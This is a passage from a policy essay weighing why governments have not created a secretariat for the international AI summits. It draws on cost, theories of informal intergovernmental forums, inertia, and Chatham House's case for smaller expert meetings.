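Cost is probably only a small part of why governments have held back. A small secretariat would cost far less each year than the main event in Geneva, and governments find that much money for projects they want. The US State Department, for instance, expects to award three agreements under Pax Silica, each worth between $1 million and $50 million.

Cost may matter more in deciding who goes first. In September, Rösti was confident of success despite what Netzwoche called a rather small budget. A minister with limited funds will find it easier to spend them on a summit that voters can see than on an office that helps the Emirates in 2028. The same is true of every host, because a secretariat mostly helps later hosts. Several governments could share the cost, but someone would have to arrange that.

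### Why states like informal forums

Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal offer a more general explanation in *Organization without delegation* (2013), which studies what they call informal intergovernmental organisations, such as the G7 and G20. These have a shared purpose, associated members and regular meetings, but no founding treaty or independent secretariat. Vabulas and Snidal argue that states deliberately choose this form when they value flexibility, want to keep control of information, need to act quickly or face great uncertainty. States prefer formal organisations when they want binding commitments, collective oversight or help with putting agreements into practice.

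AI fits the first description well. Nobody knows what the leading systems will be able to do in two years, companies and governments guard what they know about them, and few governments want to bind themselves. On this account, governments have reasons to do without a secretariat, and its absence need not be a sign of neglect. Snidal was also a main co-author of the Oxford memo, which supports a hybrid secretariat. That position is consistent with his research, because the memo proposes that the summits begin following up on promises, the kind of task informal forums handle worst.

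The AI summits are even less organised than the forums Vabulas and Snidal describe, in that they have no defined membership. The G20's members can jointly decide against a secretariat, as they in effect did at Cannes, but nobody can make that decision for the AI summits. It is therefore risky to assume that governments are satisfied without a secretariat just because the summits don't have one.

There is some evidence that governments are satisfied with the current format. More of them endorsed the New Delhi Declaration than any earlier summit text, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan have both expressed interest in hosting, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought the format had failed. But a government that is happy to host may still want better records of earlier summits.

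Governments may have held back as much from inertia as from a preference for informality. The series has no chair between summits, no meeting of officials where a proposal could be discussed and no deadline for deciding its future. A government that wanted a secretariat would have to persuade the current host to raise the matter, and the host would have to use some of its leaders' limited time on procedure. If nobody does this, the present arrangement continues without any government having rejected the alternative. The public record shows occasional interest from officials but no action, which fits inertia at least as well as it fits a deliberate choice to stay informal.

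A fixed membership and regular contact do not guarantee follow-up either. Through the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, companies report on how they manage risks. G7 officials updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but the texts that G7 leaders adopted in June did not mention it. The framework continues because the OECD runs it. A secretariat for the AI summits could similarly keep a process running while leaders focused on other issues, but it could not make them take an interest in it.

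### Doubts about the summits themselves

Some critics think governments are right not to invest more in the series, or at least that reformers should put their effort elsewhere. Chatham House argued this during the New Delhi summit, saying the event had too many participants and agendas to produce a meaningful agreement on governance. Participation had grown since 2023, and delegates now divided their attention between safety and plans to spread AI faster. Chatham House also thought no global agreement could succeed without the United States and China.

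Chatham House prefers smaller meetings of experts or regional groups, which can develop and test solutions, win the trust of specialists and then bring the results to larger gatherings. Its examples include the safety report, work on technical standards, and efforts by scientists and civil society groups to agree on "red lines" for unacceptable risks. Countries that are good at building consensus, such as Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland, could then promote the results. Chatham House also worries that a serious AI crisis may come before governments have built effective institutions, so it wants reformers to prepare plans that governments could adopt quickly if that happens.

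The prediction about New Delhi was largely correct, since the declaration was voluntary and left out frontier AI. The argument about size is also persuasive, because Bletchley and Seoul, which produced the most specific results on safety, were much smaller.

Velasco and colleagues agree with more of this than their differing recommendations suggest. Track 1 would also be a smaller group, and its interim meetings would bring experts and ministers together without the crowds. They would reply to the rest of the argument that small expert meetings rarely attract heads of government or put chief executives under pressure to promise something. In their account, the summits pushed companies to give safety a higher priority and strengthened the position of their safety teams. A conference of scientists is less able to do that, however good its proposals are.

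The two approaches also depend on each other. If experts agree on a way to test dangerous capabilities, they need a larger meeting to consider it, and under present rules they cannot know whether the next host will be interested. A standing committee, or even a published two-year agenda, would give them somewhere to send the result. Chatham House itself accepts that an imperfect summit is better than none. Its case is stronger against putting scarce effort into a large institution than against a modest office that connects the summits with the smaller meetings it favours.

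Civil society groups also complain about the number of meetings. In the May 2026 workshop, the Latin American group described "summit proliferation" as a governance problem in itself, and the Asian group wanted Switzerland to avoid drawing energy away from the UN Dialogue. For an organisation with two or three staff, each additional forum means another set of consultations, visas and travel costs. A summit secretariat could add to this burden if it organised more meetings, as the Oxford memo proposes. It could also reduce it by publishing dates early and accepting submissions that groups had already written for the UN. Governments have not yet done either, and small organisations are planning for both New York in May and Geneva in June.
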